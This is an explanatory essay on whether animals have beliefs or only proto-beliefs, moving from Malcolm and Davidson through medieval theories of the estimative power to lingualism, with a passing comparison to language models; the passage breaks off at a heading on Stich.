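# Whether animals have beliefs or simpler belief-like states, and what follows for artificial systems

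## What it means to say that an animal believes something

Many animals behave as if they took certain things to be true. A dog waits at the door when its owner is due home, and a jay flies back to where it hid a nut. Philosophers have argued at least since the Middle Ages over whether such animals have beliefs or only simpler states that resemble beliefs in some respects. Comparative psychology, the experimental study of how different species learn and think, now supplies much of the evidence. A similar question arises for language models, the neural networks behind today's chat assistants. They produce fluent statements about the world, and people disagree about whether anything in them amounts to taking those statements to be true.

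The standard example comes from *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972) by Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who followed Wittgenstein. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog does not see the swerve, so it runs to the oak, stands up against the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

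It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, and anyone who says so is claiming quite a lot. They imply that the dog is mistaken, because the cat is elsewhere. They also explain that the dog barks at this tree and not the other because it wants the cat and thinks the cat is there. It is less clear whether they also mean that the dog thinks of the tree as an oak. Davidson, who borrowed the story for his own case against animal thought, pointed out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and few people would say that a dog has beliefs about the age of trees.

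One solution is to read "the dog believes the cat is up the tree" more modestly. Philosophers distinguish a *de dicto* ascription, which reports how the believer conceives of the matter, from a *de re* ascription, which only picks out what the belief is about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Armstrong held that everyday talk about what dogs believe is *de re*. On his reading, the dog has concepts of some kind for cats, trees and one thing being up another, but the speaker stays neutral about what those concepts are like for the dog. A speaker can therefore call the tree the oldest one in sight without implying that the dog thinks of it that way, though this reading still assumes that the dog has concepts.

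Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from *having the thought* that it is so. Having the thought means framing a proposition, which he held dogs do not do, but he saw no reason in this to doubt that a dog thinks the cat is in the tree. In later work he discussed a cat watching a mouse hole. People say the cat believes a mouse may come out. Österman, in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, quotes Malcolm as writing that such a belief is "nothing other than this behaviour in these circumstances", and so not a hidden source of the behaviour. Alasdair MacIntyre argued instead that to credit an animal with beliefs is to credit it with conceptual abilities, and that dogs and, more plainly, dolphins have these abilities, since they can notice that they were wrong and change their behaviour.

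Österman sides with Malcolm and objects that MacIntyre leaves us guessing at invisible states behind the animal's behaviour. But Malcolm's reading also faces an objection, because a dog that feared the cat would avoid the oak while holding the same belief about where the cat was. If one belief can lead to barking or flight, depending on what the dog wants, it is hard to see how the belief could simply be the behaviour. Malcolm could reply that he meant a larger pattern, of which the barking is only a part. Even so, most parties to the dispute treat belief as a state that helps to produce behaviour, and argue about which creatures have it.

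### Belief, concept and proto-belief

On that understanding, a belief is a state of taking something to be so. It can be true or false, and it guides action together with what the agent wants.

A belief needs a content that could be true or false, and the believer has to take it to be true. Some older definitions leave out part of this. David Hume, who thought it obvious that animals believe and reason, defined belief as a "lively idea", a vivid image that comes from past experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone who looks down a railway line, then shuts their eyes and pictures the rails meeting in the distance, has a vivid image but does not believe that the rails meet. An image of red also falls short of the belief that red is the colour of blood, because the image alone is neither true nor false.

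Philosophers call a content of this kind a proposition. A "that" clause can state it, as in "that the cat is in the tree". A mental state directed at a proposition is a propositional attitude, and beliefs, hopes and fears are all examples. The animal's state need not have parts that match the words of the clause, since, as Malcolm warned, "grammatical form is no index of psychological reality".

A concept is an ability to think of something as being of a certain kind, and it can be reused in other thoughts. A dog with a concept of cats can think today that a cat is up the oak and tomorrow that one is under the car. Philosophers disagree about how much this ability must include. In a 2001 experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers trained honeybees to fly down whichever corridor was the same colour as the room they had entered by. When the researchers switched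 from colours to smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. Other bees, which had learned to pick the different colour, picked the different smell. The bees had transferred something from one sense to another, which the researchers took to be a general rule of "same" or "different". A sceptic might say that a mechanism that merely compares the present stimulus with the last one could produce the same behaviour. In *Articulating Reasons*, the philosopher Brandom sets a far higher standard, which no bee comes near meeting. In his view, to grasp a concept is to know in practice what else applying it commits one to, what would entitle one to apply it and what would rule it out.

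An animal that falls short of such a standard may still have a proto-belief, a state that represents how things are and guides action but lacks some feature that a given philosopher considers essential to belief. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley describes something close to this for action. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for what they do in one kind of situation but can't carry those reasons over to others. An animal might solve a problem when a rival is involved but fail at a problem of the same form when there is no rival. But she insists that the animal must be capable of mistakes, or the reasons would not be its own.

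Whether animals are conscious is a separate question from whether they have beliefs. People often treat the two together, partly because of René Descartes. On a common reading, which some commentators reject, he argued that animals lack thought because they lack speech, and that they therefore lack all consciousness. But a creature might feel pain without believing anything, and a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France without thinking about it. Evidence that a dog has beliefs therefore does not show that it feels anything, unless one adds a theory connecting belief to feeling.

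### Four demands

People who disagree about whether animals have beliefs often have different requirements for belief in mind. There are at least four, and an animal could meet some without meeting the others.

To believe something, an animal must first represent how things are. Malcolm's dog seems to do this, because it gets something wrong, and it could not do so without taking things to be a certain way. Some accounts make this requirement very easy to meet. Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if it is useful to describe it in those terms. By this standard, even a thermostat counts, because it "believes" that the room is at a certain temperature and "wants" it warmer. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, find this standard too broad to help with the question about animals, since we can explain everything a thermostat does without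 any mental vocabulary.

Combining representations in inference is a further ability. Suppose the dog has learned that cats in the oak always come down by the garden wall. If it leaves the trunk to wait at the wall, it has combined old information with new to reach a conclusion that neither contained. A dog could register where the cat is without being able to do this. Brandom considers the ability to infer central to thought. On his view, to think that something is the case is to hold something that can serve as a premise and can itself need reasons.

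An animal with beliefs must also be sensitive to its evidence, though it does not have to scrutinise it. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle at a waterhole that looks round, detects no predator and forms the belief that it is safe to drink. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it replaces that belief with its opposite and runs. They call this unreflective responsiveness, because the gazelle treats the rustle as a reason without representing it *as* a reason. The example is hypothetical and proves nothing about real gazelles, but it shows how modest the requirement is.

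Scrutiny is the most demanding of the four. Melis and Monsó's model is Sherlock Holmes, who concludes that the butler is guilty after carefully reviewing what he knows. A belief is rational in this strong sense if the believer holds it for reasons it can recognise as reasons and reassess. Strict opponents of animal rationality hold that a belief must meet this standard to count as rational.

If gazelles never reflect on their reasons, they lack rational belief in the strong sense. It does not follow that they lack belief altogether unless belief itself requires reflection, which is the point in dispute.

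It also explains why comparative psychologists, as Melis and Monsó observe, have run no studies to find out whether animals have beliefs. They assume that animals do, and then test something narrower, such as whether an animal knows that its beliefs can be false. These tests can show that a species meets one of the four demands, but not which of the demands a state must meet to count as a belief.

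### Rational behaviour and rational processes

The word "rational" needs the same care. Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further away, which gets them the most energy for their effort. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other may refuse. Chimpanzees who played it accepted whatever they were offered, fair or not, as an agent that cared only about its own gain would. In both cases the animals chose effective means to an end. Oelze (2018), in *Animal Rationality*, calls this behavioural rationality. The standard is low enough that institutions, machines and genes can meet it, and Melis and Monsó add digestive systems to the list.

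Process rationality concerns whether something like reasoning produced the behaviour. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas observed that an arrow flies straight at its target as if directed by its own reason, but the reason is the archer's. He said the same of clocks. As Oelze explains, Aquinas and other medieval followers of Aristotle also held that only a being with the faculty of reason could go through a rational process. Animals were therefore hard for them to explain, because animals lacked this faculty by definition yet did things that anyone would attribute to reasoning in a human.

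An arrow can behave well without any rational process inside it. Malcolm's dog may show the reverse, a rational process that leads to unsuccessful behavior. Its barking achieves nothing, but the dog last saw the cat running toward the oak, so the oak was the sensible place to look. We can credit the dog for this only by describing how it took things to be.

Melis and Monsó use the example of a woman catching a ball. Her belief about where the ball is and her desire to catch it explain why she catches it. An explanation of why a single muscle in her arm contracts would mention nerves and tissue instead of her desire. Both explanations can be correct. The question of belief is about the whole agent, and a complete physiology of a dog would not by itself answer it.

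### Stressing difference or stressing continuity

Writers on animal minds also differ in where they begin. Brandom says a theory can start from what concept users share with other creatures and add the differences later, or start from what is special about using concepts and then find a place for other creatures. He says the first approach risks understating the differences and the second risks understating the similarities. His own book takes the second approach because he is more interested in what separates concept users from other creatures than in what unites them.

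Later authors speak of assimilationists, who explain animal behaviour by stressing its continuity with human thought, and differentialists, who stress the difference. Oelze shows that these labels should be kept separate from the question of whether humans differ from animals in kind or, as Charles Darwin held, only in degree, though many of these authors tie the two together. Nearly every medieval author he studies denied intellect to animals, so tying them together would make nearly every one a differentialist and hide large disagreements over how to explain what a sheep or a dog does. Albertus Magnus, for example, thought that humans differ from a horse or a lion by more than species, but he also allowed that some of the higher animals can reason in a simple way by means of their inner senses. So one can hold that humans differ from animals in kind and still explain much animal behaviour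 by processes that resemble human ones. Brandom had already allowed for this, since he treated the choice of starting point as more or less independent of how sharp the boundary is.

Scientists are divided in a similar way. Dennett called them "romantic" if they see human traits across the animal kingdom and "killjoy" if they deny them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) treats such leanings as theoretical commitments that shape how researchers perceive their data. That is a reason to look at what an animal did before looking at what the experimenters called it.

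### The positions and where they part

Medieval Aristotelians held that animals judge without reason, using an inner sense called the estimative power, which lets a sheep perceive that a wolf is dangerous. Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs. John McDowell, Matthew Boyle and others hold that reason makes human belief a different kind of state from anything in other animals. Some philosophers credit animals with various kinds of proto-belief. Other philosophers, and most comparative psychologists, hold that many animals simply have beliefs.

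These camps disagree about whether a state can have content without language. Brandom thinks that neither believing nor asserting makes sense without the other, while Melis and Monsó think that animals can have concepts, and so beliefs, without any language. The camps also disagree about whether a creature that cannot examine its reasons has a lesser kind of belief, or has ordinary beliefs but can say less about them.

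The remaining dispute is over how to choose between explanations of behaviour. Hume argued that when animals behave as we do, the same sort of mental cause must be responsible. But a toy robot dog can be built to bark at a tree, and hardly anyone would infer from this that it has a belief. Many psychologists have instead followed Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one suffices. Two observers may agree about everything Malcolm's dog did, yet one may hold that it believes the cat is in the oak and the other that it has merely learned to bark where cats disappear. To decide between them, researchers need to find a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

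## Medieval accounts of judgment without reason

Medieval philosophers took from Aristotle a psychology in which animals have senses but no intellect. In this psychology, intellect is the power by which humans form concepts, join them into judgments and draw conclusions from those judgments. Without it, an animal has no concept of a wolf or of danger, so it cannot judge that a wolf is dangerous, and it has no judgments to reason from.

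The Persian philosopher and physician Avicenna (980–1037) held that every sheep fears the wolf, even a sheep that has never seen one, and later writers took the example from him. Past injury therefore cannot explain the fear. Aquinas pointed out that the wolf's colour and shape cannot explain it either, since neither is unpleasant to look at. The sheep seems to respond to the danger itself, which it cannot see or smell and has no concept of.

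These writers nonetheless said that the sheep "judges" the wolf to be dangerous. Oelze traces this usage partly to translation. Aristotle had used the verb *krinein* for how the senses distinguish yellow from green or bitter from sweet, and his Latin translators rendered it as *iudicare*, to judge. One could object that a magnet also separates iron from gold, and nobody thinks that magnets judge. Using the word therefore doesn't show that the sheep judges, and a defender of the theory has to explain what happens in the sheep beyond this kind of sorting.

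### Avicenna's sheep

According to Avicenna, when a sheep meets a wolf, its outer senses take in the wolf's colour, shape, smell and growl. No single outer sense registers both colour and sound, so the sheep needs a further power, which Avicenna called the common sense, to perceive one thing that is both grey and growling. This is the first of his five inner senses. He argued that animals could not live without it, because a smell would never lead them to food. Another inner sense, the imagination, keeps the image after the wolf has gone.

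The sheep's image of a large, grey, growling thing does not by itself explain why the sheep runs. As Oelze observes, a second wolf looking at the first would presumably have much the same image but stay where it was. Avicenna therefore added the estimative power, by which an animal perceives what his Latin translators called intentions. These are features that the outer senses do not pick up, such as the hostility of a wolf or the friendliness of another sheep. The sheep perceives the wolf's hostility along with its image, which arouses fear, and the fear makes it run.

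Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Avicenna vi* treats the estimative power as Avicenna's own innovation. But Kenny's *Ibn-Sīnā and Thomas Aquinas on the Inner Senses* quotes a line from the earlier philosopher al-Fārābī that already names the power and gives the sheep as its example. Avicenna did work out how it fits with the other powers. He placed stored images at the front of the brain, stored intentions in a separate memory at the back, and the estimative power in the middle, with access to both.

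The same power accounts for some learned reactions. A person who has tasted honey sees something yellow and judges it sweet without tasting it. The judgment can be wrong. Alwishah's *Avicenna on Animal Self-Awareness, Cognition and Identity* discusses someone who finds honey disgusting because it looks like bile. According to the Latin text of Avicenna, the soul follows estimation here even though the intellect disagrees. So humans have this power too, and they can follow it even when they know its judgment is wrong.

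In Avicenna's example, a dog that was once hit with a stick runs from sticks because it connects their appearance with the harmfulness it perceived before. According to Alwishah, the dog imagines being hit as if it were happening now, rather than remembering the beating as a past event. Avicenna explained apparent foresight in the same way. He thought that an ant carrying food to its nest experiences rain as already falling, rather than predicting it.

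Alwishah reports that Avicenna compared the place of estimation in animals to that of intellect in humans. But Avicenna limited estimation to judgments about particular things, and these judgments always involve a sensory image. In *Why is the Sheep Afraid of the Wolf?*, Perler (2012) calls such judgments associative. The sheep perceives a bundle of features that a human would describe as "grayish, big, growling, hostile", but it does not apply the predicate "dangerous" to a subject, "this wolf". Kenny similarly writes that the sheep perceives the wolf *as* harmful but does not perceive *that* it is harmful.

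Scholars disagree about where Avicenna locates the hostility. Perler thinks it belongs to the wolf. He suggests that it is a relational property, just as food is good for a hungry person but not for one who has just eaten, though the wolf has it whether or not a sheep is looking. Toivanen (2020), in *Estimative Power as a Social Sense*, holds instead that "intention" refers to the sheep's judgment about what the wolf means for it. He adds that many Latin readers treated intentions as properties of objects. Roger Bacon, for example, thought that one sheep gives off an influence that soothes the organ of estimation in another, and that this is why sheep do not flee each other.

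### Aquinas and natural judgment

Thomas Aquinas adopted most of this scheme in the thirteenth century. He dropped one of the five inner senses, the power of recombining images, which lets someone who has seen gold and a mountain picture a golden mountain. Aquinas saw no sign of this ability in animals, and he thought ordinary imagination could account for it in humans. Avicenna had credited animals with more of this ability. On Alwishah's account, Avicenna's caged animal can picture something like grazing in an open field, and the contrast with its present state moves it to try to get out.

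Aquinas called the sheep's judgment that it should flee the wolf a natural judgment. He placed it between the fall of a stone, which involves no judgment, and the judgment of a person, who can compare running from the wolf with standing still and decide on either. The sheep makes no comparison, and nature has "determined" its judgment "to one thing". Similarly, a bird that gathers straw for its nest perceives this straw as useful, but it has no grasp of usefulness in general and so could not consider what makes straw useful.

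Aquinas still allowed animals a likeness of free choice. An animal does nothing unless it judges that it should, so its behaviour, unlike a stone's fall, depends on a cognitive state of its own. For this reason, Oelze rejects the suggestion that Aquinas believed in a "total determinism" of animals. But the freedom is small, because the animal acts on its judgment and does not control what it judges.

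Aquinas says that animals learn to take something as a friend or an enemy by remembering past kindness or blows, so two dogs with different histories can judge the same man differently. Nature still leaves a dog with a given history only one judgment open to it at a time. Perler makes the account sound more rigid than this when he writes that individual animals cannot differ, and that every dog is joyful when it meets its master.

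### Replacing a judgment and correcting it

Training best illustrates Aquinas's view that animals cannot correct their judgments. Suppose a dog fears sticks, and a trainer handles sticks around it until the fear goes. The dog used to judge sticks painful and now judges them harmless. Oelze, who develops this case from Aquinas's remarks, says that one judgment has replaced another. The dog has not corrected its first judgment, because that would require considering it, finding it false and giving it up for that reason. Aquinas held that animals cannot do this because they do not "judge about their own judgment".

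Humans also start from instinct, but they can correct their first judgments. Aquinas noted that babies take the breast without being taught. Perler imagines an adult who is afraid of a wolf, then looks more carefully and sees that it is on a leash. This person can ask whether the wolf is really dangerous and conclude that the first impression was wrong. The fear may still take a while to fade. Aquinas acknowledged this when he compared reason's control over the passions to political rule that meets with opposition.

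Replacement and correction can produce the same behavior, since either may end with a dog lying calmly next to a stick. Replacement is also enough for the gazelle that Melis and Monsó imagine, which stops taking the waterhole to be safe when it hears a rustle. But an animal limited to replacement could not regard its earlier judgment as a mistake, so it could not ask what had misled it or whether its other judgments had gone wrong in the same way.

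Aquinas relied on his list of mental powers, rather than on watching dogs, to conclude that animals cannot monitor their own judgments. An animal can register that it is seeing something because the common sense ranks above the outer senses and can monitor them. No power in an animal ranks above estimation, so none can monitor the judgments that estimation produces. This conclusion depends on the list being right, and Aquinas was sometimes wrong about animals for this kind of reason. He thought bees were unteachable because they could not hear a teacher, but the honeybees that researchers trained in 2001 learned from colours and smells.

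### Albert's wolves and apes

Albertus Magnus, who taught Aquinas, wrote that wolves are more timid in the forest than in open fields because they often mistake trees for men there. An anonymous author of the same century similarly wrote that donkeys fear water more than lions because they see their own frightening faces in it.

A creature without propositions may be unable to make mistakes at all. Oelze, in *Können Tiere irren?* ("Can Animals Err?"), points out that people call a thermometer mistaken when it shows the wrong temperature, but they mean only that it has malfunctioned. If a real mistake requires accepting a false proposition, then either Albert's wolf has propositional attitudes or it makes no mistake. The alternative is to allow for a simpler kind of mistake. The wolf's case supports this, because its eyes may be working perfectly when they correctly register something dark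 among the trees. The wolf goes wrong only in what it takes the dark thing to be, and that error makes it run.

Albert agreed that an animal cannot find its own errors. According to Oelze, this would mean that the wolf might take the thing for a man at one moment and a tree at the next without noticing that its judgment had changed. The wolf's judgment can be false without the wolf being able to tell.

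Albert thought some species judge better than others, and he ranked apes above most of them. In his view, other animals estimate what is harmful or useful to themselves, while an ape also does so for others. He reported that an ape which sees an infant will direct it to its mother's breast, and will do the same with a human child if people let it. From this and from apes' close physical resemblance to humans, he concluded that their estimation is closer to reason than that of other animals. He went further with pygmies, whom he did not count as human, and credited them with a "shadow of reason". He thought they could still err, because this shadow of reason had no connection with an intellect.

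Oelze compares the ape story with modern research on whether apes attribute desires to others, but the story doesn't show that the ape did this. The ape might have learned to associate infants with breasts without having any idea that the infant was hungry, and Albert describes nothing that would rule this out. His account does extend estimation in one respect, because the ape perceives what is useful to another rather than to itself.

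### Olivi on comparison

Peter of John Olivi, a Franciscan of the later thirteenth century, thought that even the sheep's judgment was more complicated than it looked. To have something to run from, the sheep must apprehend hostility, the wolf as hostile, and itself as the target. An unordered bundle of features, like the one Perler finds in Avicenna, would leave open who is hostile to whom. Olivi's sheep comes close to judging "that thing is hostile to me", though he did not credit it with the concepts to put it that way.

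Olivi found a stronger case in animals under attack. A dog or a snake that cannot protect its whole body will expose another part to save its head. Olivi argued that the animal prefers its head to the other part, and that this preference requires a single power aware of both, which neither sight nor touch could provide alone. He concluded that animals have a common power that compares the two and shows which to prefer, and he called the result a reflective judgment. He attributed this judgment to the common sense, since he did not divide the inner senses into separate powers as Avicenna had.

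Olivi added that the animal's reflection lacks the "completeness and altitude" of a human's. He also denied that animals judge with full affirmation. Oelze suggests that the animal can reflect only on what matters immediately for its survival. This reading is plausible but goes beyond Olivi's words.

One objection is that a snake might cover its head by instinct, as people do when something flies at them, in which case the behaviour would show a fixed priority and not a comparison. Oelze replies on Olivi's behalf that an animal's preferences also depend on what it has learned from experience brings pleasure or pain. But an animal could surely shield its head without ever having been hit there. The behaviour shows that something in the snake ranks its head above its tail, but not that the snake weighs one against the other at the time.

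Olivi may also have allowed animals a representation that covers more than one thing. Oelze describes it as a patchwork of many particular images, more general than any one of them but short of the abstract concept an intellect would form. Oelze admits that it is unclear whether Olivi had exactly this in mind. If he did, he was unusual, because most of the thinkers Oelze studies held that animals notice likenesses but did not credit them with any general representation.

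### Buridan's third fire

John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, gave the most careful argument that animals can make judgments about things they have not met before. Suppose you have touched two fires and found both hot. You now see a third and judge that it is hot before you touch it. You do this by noticing that it resembles the others and applying what you remember of them. You are not sensing its heat, because you have not felt it yet, and you are not remembering its heat in Buridan's strict sense, because one can remember only what one has already known. Buridan called this a judgment by experience and said that animals use such judgments just as humans do. For example, a dog that someone has hurt with a stone will fear a different stone.

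According to Buridan, the dog judges this particular stone by its likeness to earlier ones, without forming a general rule that stones hurt, though it may seem to have learned one. He attributed this to estimation, and remarked that a puppy can do it although it has no intellect.

Buridan thought that animals such as his dog can recognise that several individuals have something in common, and he denied them only universal judgment. Aquinas could not easily have agreed. On a reading of Aquinas that Oelze cites, this recognition requires the cogitative power, which compares particular things and is the human counterpart of estimation in animals.

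But likeness is a weaker basis than Buridan made it seem, because any two objects are alike in some way. A stone, for example, can weigh as much as a loaf of bread. The dog has to respond to the likenesses that matter, and Buridan says little about how it selects them. If it treats the new thing as a member of a kind, it comes close to having a concept. Another explanation is that certain shapes and colours simply trigger the old fear. This avoids attributing a concept to the dog, but it may then be unclear why the result should be called a judgment.

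### Ockham on judging and perceiving

William of Ockham found it surprising that anyone would say the senses "judge." He argued that to judge is to take a position on something complex, which one must first put together from its parts, and that the senses cannot combine things in this way. A person, for example, must combine "wolf" and "dangerous" before agreeing that the wolf is dangerous.

Yet he also wrote that animals judge between harmful and useful things, as do young children and people with severe mental disabilities. He reconciled the two claims by saying that in these cases the judgment is not a separate act from perceiving. A healthy adult perceives the wolf and then judges it dangerous. A sheep only perceives the wolf, and its judgment is just this simple perception.

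Oelze objects that Ockham uses a double standard, with a demanding notion of judgment for adults and an easy one for everyone else. But the distinction has a real basis. If judging is a second act, added to perceiving, a person can perceive something and withhold judgment, as when someone sees a stick in water look bent and declines to believe it. Ockham's sheep has no second act to withhold. Ockham's secretary, Adam Wodeham, and Gregory of Rimini disagreed about whether such a creature should count as judging at all.

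### States short of rational belief

Alwishah notes that Aristotle and Avicenna both denied that animals believe. Their Latin followers thought that a judgment in the strict sense was a proposition built from concepts. They needed another kind of state to explain the behavior of sheep and wolves, and their theories of estimation describe what is, in modern terms, a proto-belief.

Animal judgment lacks three things that the medieval Latin writers thought essential to full judgment. The animal never grasps universals, so it fears this wolf but has no view about wolves in general. It does not predicate one thing of another, although Olivi's sheep comes close. And it cannot reflect on its judgments so as to reject one as false, which rational belief requires. These writers mostly agreed on all this, but they disagreed about how much an animal could do without intellect. Buridan and Olivi thought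 it could do a good deal more than Aquinas allowed.

The sheep's judgment also differs from belief in a way they discussed less. What a belief leads to depends on what the believer wants, but to perceive the wolf as hostile is already to perceive it as something to flee. The sheep's judgment combines a view of how things are with a push to act. Some estimative judgments work much more like ordinary beliefs. Avicenna attributed the observer's judgment that the yellow stuff is sweet to the same power, yet a hungry person who makes that judgment will eat the stuff and a full one may leave it alone.

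### Does estimation explain the flight?

Appealing to the estimative power can look like the answer of a medical student in a Molière comedy, who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If we say that a sheep runs from dangerous animals because it has a power of perceiving danger, we seem to have learned little more than that it runs from them.

Alwishah reports a dilemma posed by Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī, a later critic of Avicenna. If the sheep perceives hostility apart from the wolf's visible form, then hostility is a universal, which only an intellect could grasp. If the sheep perceives hostility in that form, then the senses that perceive the form should also perceive the hostility, and no special power is needed.

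Alwishah answers that estimation judges the wolf to be hostile, rather than only receiving its hostility. On his reconstruction, the sheep connects the wolf with remembered images of claws, teeth and a hungry growl, imagines that the wolf is attacking it now, and so takes the wolf to be hostile. This gives estimation an active role, but it fits an experienced sheep much better than the sheep in the original example, which has never met a wolf. That sheep may have no memories of claws and growls, and if it does, we still have to explain why they frighten it.

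Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, argued against the idea that a lamb flees a wolf because it perceives the wolf's hostility (an "intention"). He imagined a miracle that made a ewe look and sound exactly like a wolf while she kept her own nature and her affection for her lamb. The lamb would run away from her. Since she has no hostility for it to perceive, the wolfish look and sound must be enough to frighten it, and the same should be true of real wolves.

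Perler suggests that Avicenna could reply that the lamb perceives an *apparent* hostility, which the ewe's misleading appearance creates. This preserves the idea that the lamb takes her to be hostile, but it gives up the view Scotus was attacking. If an appearance of hostility can cause the lamb to flee when no hostility is present, then real hostility is not needed to explain why a sheep flees a wolf. The objection refutes the view that intentions are extra properties that travel from the wolf to the sheep. It is much weaker if an intention is the sheep's own judgment, as Toivanen reads Avicenna. Olivi had also denied that intentions are a special kind of object.

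On that reading, the theory does explain some things. It explains why animals with similar images of a wolf behave differently, because it separates the image from what the animal makes of it. It also gives a single account of the dog's learned fear of sticks and the sheep's unlearned fear of wolves. And it makes testable predictions, which an appeal to a sleep-inducing power does not. Although his anatomy was crude, Avicenna wrote that injury to the front of the brain disturbs stored images, while injury to the back disturbs the memory of what things mean to the animal.

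Aquinas's account of animal judgment is weakest at explaining conflicts between motives. Suppose an animal sees food and an enemy at the same time and runs. Aquinas did not discuss such a case, but Oelze thinks he would have said that the judgment to flee is naturally stronger. If the animal had stayed to eat, one could just as easily say that the judgment to eat was stronger. Unless someone can predict which judgment the animal will act on, calling that judgment stronger only describes what the animal did. Nature alone does not fix which judgment is stronger, since training can change it, as Avicenna's example of a hungry hunting dog that brings its prey to its master shows.

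The unlearned fear remains the hardest case, although the estimative power was meant to explain it. Aquinas said that nature had instilled the sheep's judgment. That explains in very general terms where the fear comes from, but not how a grey shape produces it in a lamb that has never seen a wolf. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, defends a broader version of Aquinas's estimative sense, but accepts that explaining such fear also requires an account of how animals become attuned, as they develop, to what their surroundings offer them. He also regards the medieval list of inner senses as provisional, and thinks that researchers will need evidence from brain damage, among other things, to revise it.

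## The view that belief requires language

Medieval philosophers denied full judgment to animals on the grounds that animals lacked intellect. Descartes appealed to their lack of language instead. He knew that animals cry out in fear or hunger, but he said that no animal had ever put signs together to declare a thought. He argued that a lack of speech organs could not explain this, since magpies and parrots have them and people born deaf invent signs without using those organs. Nor could a lack of intelligence, since even the dullest people can speak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that animals declare no thoughts because they have none.

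One can accept these observations without accepting the conclusion. Some researchers who follow Noam Chomsky think animals lack language because they lack recursion, the ability to build endlessly many expressions from a finite stock of elements. An animal without recursion might still have many thoughts but be unable to put them into sentences.

Descartes treated animals' lack of speech as evidence that they do not think. Some twentieth-century philosophers went further and claimed that a creature without language could not have beliefs, whatever else it did. Glock, in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach*, calls this lingualism. He describes it as a claim about what the concept of belief requires, so if it is right, no experiment on an animal without language could show that it believes anything. Lingualism is about public languages such as English. Jerry Fodor also thought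 that belief needs a language, but he meant an inner language of thought, a system of representation whose parts combine as words do in sentences. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that on Fodor's view a dog could have such a system without being able to speak or understand a word.

### Thinking that p and having the thought that p

Malcolm's distinction between thinking that something is so and having the thought that it is so was meant to answer Descartes. By "thought" Descartes seems to have meant a thought that comes to mind at a particular moment. For example, a woman on a bus may suddenly have the thought that she left the oven on. Nothing on the bus need have prompted the thought, and it need not bear on what she is doing. Speech can also be unprompted and unrelated to what the speaker is doing, so it is natural to treat it as the sign of these thoughts. Malcolm agreed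 with Descartes that dogs do not have such thoughts.

But the woman also thought all morning that the oven was off, though the thought never occurred to her. Most of what people think at any given time is like this, and it shows in what they do and what would surprise them. On Malcolm's view, the dog at the foot of the oak thinks in this way.

Malcolm's distinction removes one reason for denying that dogs think, but it gives little reason to say that they do, except that people find it natural to say so. This is weak evidence, since people also talk naturally about what their cars want. Some philosophers think Malcolm is too cautious about whether thoughts occur to animals. They cite insight learning, in which an animal reaches a solution suddenly rather than by trial and error, as evidence that thoughts do.

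Donald Davidson's arguments threaten even the modest kind of thinking that Malcolm left to the dog.

### Davidson's argument from holism

Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that only creatures with language have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he asked what makes any creature rational and answered that it is having propositional attitudes. He did not try to settle whether dolphins, apes or human embryos are rational, or whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

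The oak that is also the oldest tree in sight made it hard to say how Malcolm's dog thinks of the tree. Davidson's holism, his view that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs, makes it hard to say that the dog has a belief about a tree at all. The argument runs:

1. A belief is about cats only if the believer has a great many other beliefs about cats and related things, most of them true.
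2. A dog does not have these other beliefs, or at least nothing in its behaviour could show that it has them.
3. Therefore a dog has no belief about a cat, or at least nobody is entitled to say that it has one.

An example shows the appeal of the first premise. A man says that he has a cat at home, then adds that cats are hollow, that they grow on bushes and that people post letters in them. At some point his listeners will stop thinking that he has strange opinions about cats and start wondering what he is talking about. Davidson wrote that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus", and he thought that having too few beliefs blurs it too.

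It is unclear how many background beliefs a creature needs in order to think about something. Davidson wrote of "endless" true beliefs. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs, so a thoroughgoing holism would leave no two people with beliefs about the same thing. Davidson has a partial defence, because he said that thinking about cats requires no fixed list of beliefs. A vet and a five-year-old can both think about cats despite having very different beliefs about them. But if the five-year-old can do so, "endless" looks like an exaggeration, and a dog has some claim to think about cats too, since it expects them to run from it, climb and scratch. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, see no sharp line between a web of beliefs that is rich enough and one that is too poor. They conclude that states can be more or less belief-like,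 and they argue that holism is compatible with this.

The second premise is true of some background beliefs and false of others. A dog that believes cats go on existing when they are out of sight should look behind the oak for a cat that ran there, while a dog without that belief should lose interest. Researchers have run such tests on infants and many animals, using hidden objects, and Starzak and Newen report that both represent objects as stable. It is much harder to imagine what a dog could do to show that it takes cats to be living organisms.

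Davidson would add that no behaviour shows that the dog is thinking of a cat rather than the surface of a cat or one stage in a cat's history. This is true, because whoever chases a cat also chases its surface. But W. V. Quine had raised the same puzzle about human speech. When a linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by, the stranger might mean the rabbit or its attached parts. If these competing interpretations do not stop us from crediting the stranger with a belief about a rabbit, they should not stop us from crediting the dog with a belief about a cat.

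Speech does narrow the possible explanations of behavior in more ordinary cases. Davidson imagined a person pulling on both ends of a string. She might want to move the ends in opposite directions, or she might be having a contest with herself to see which side wins. Then somebody tells us that she wants to break the string. A dog can't give us this kind of explanation, but an experimenter can also rule out some explanations by changing the situation and watching again. If the dog barks up the oak only while the trunk smells of cat, we have learned something about what it was responding to.

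### Stich and the bone

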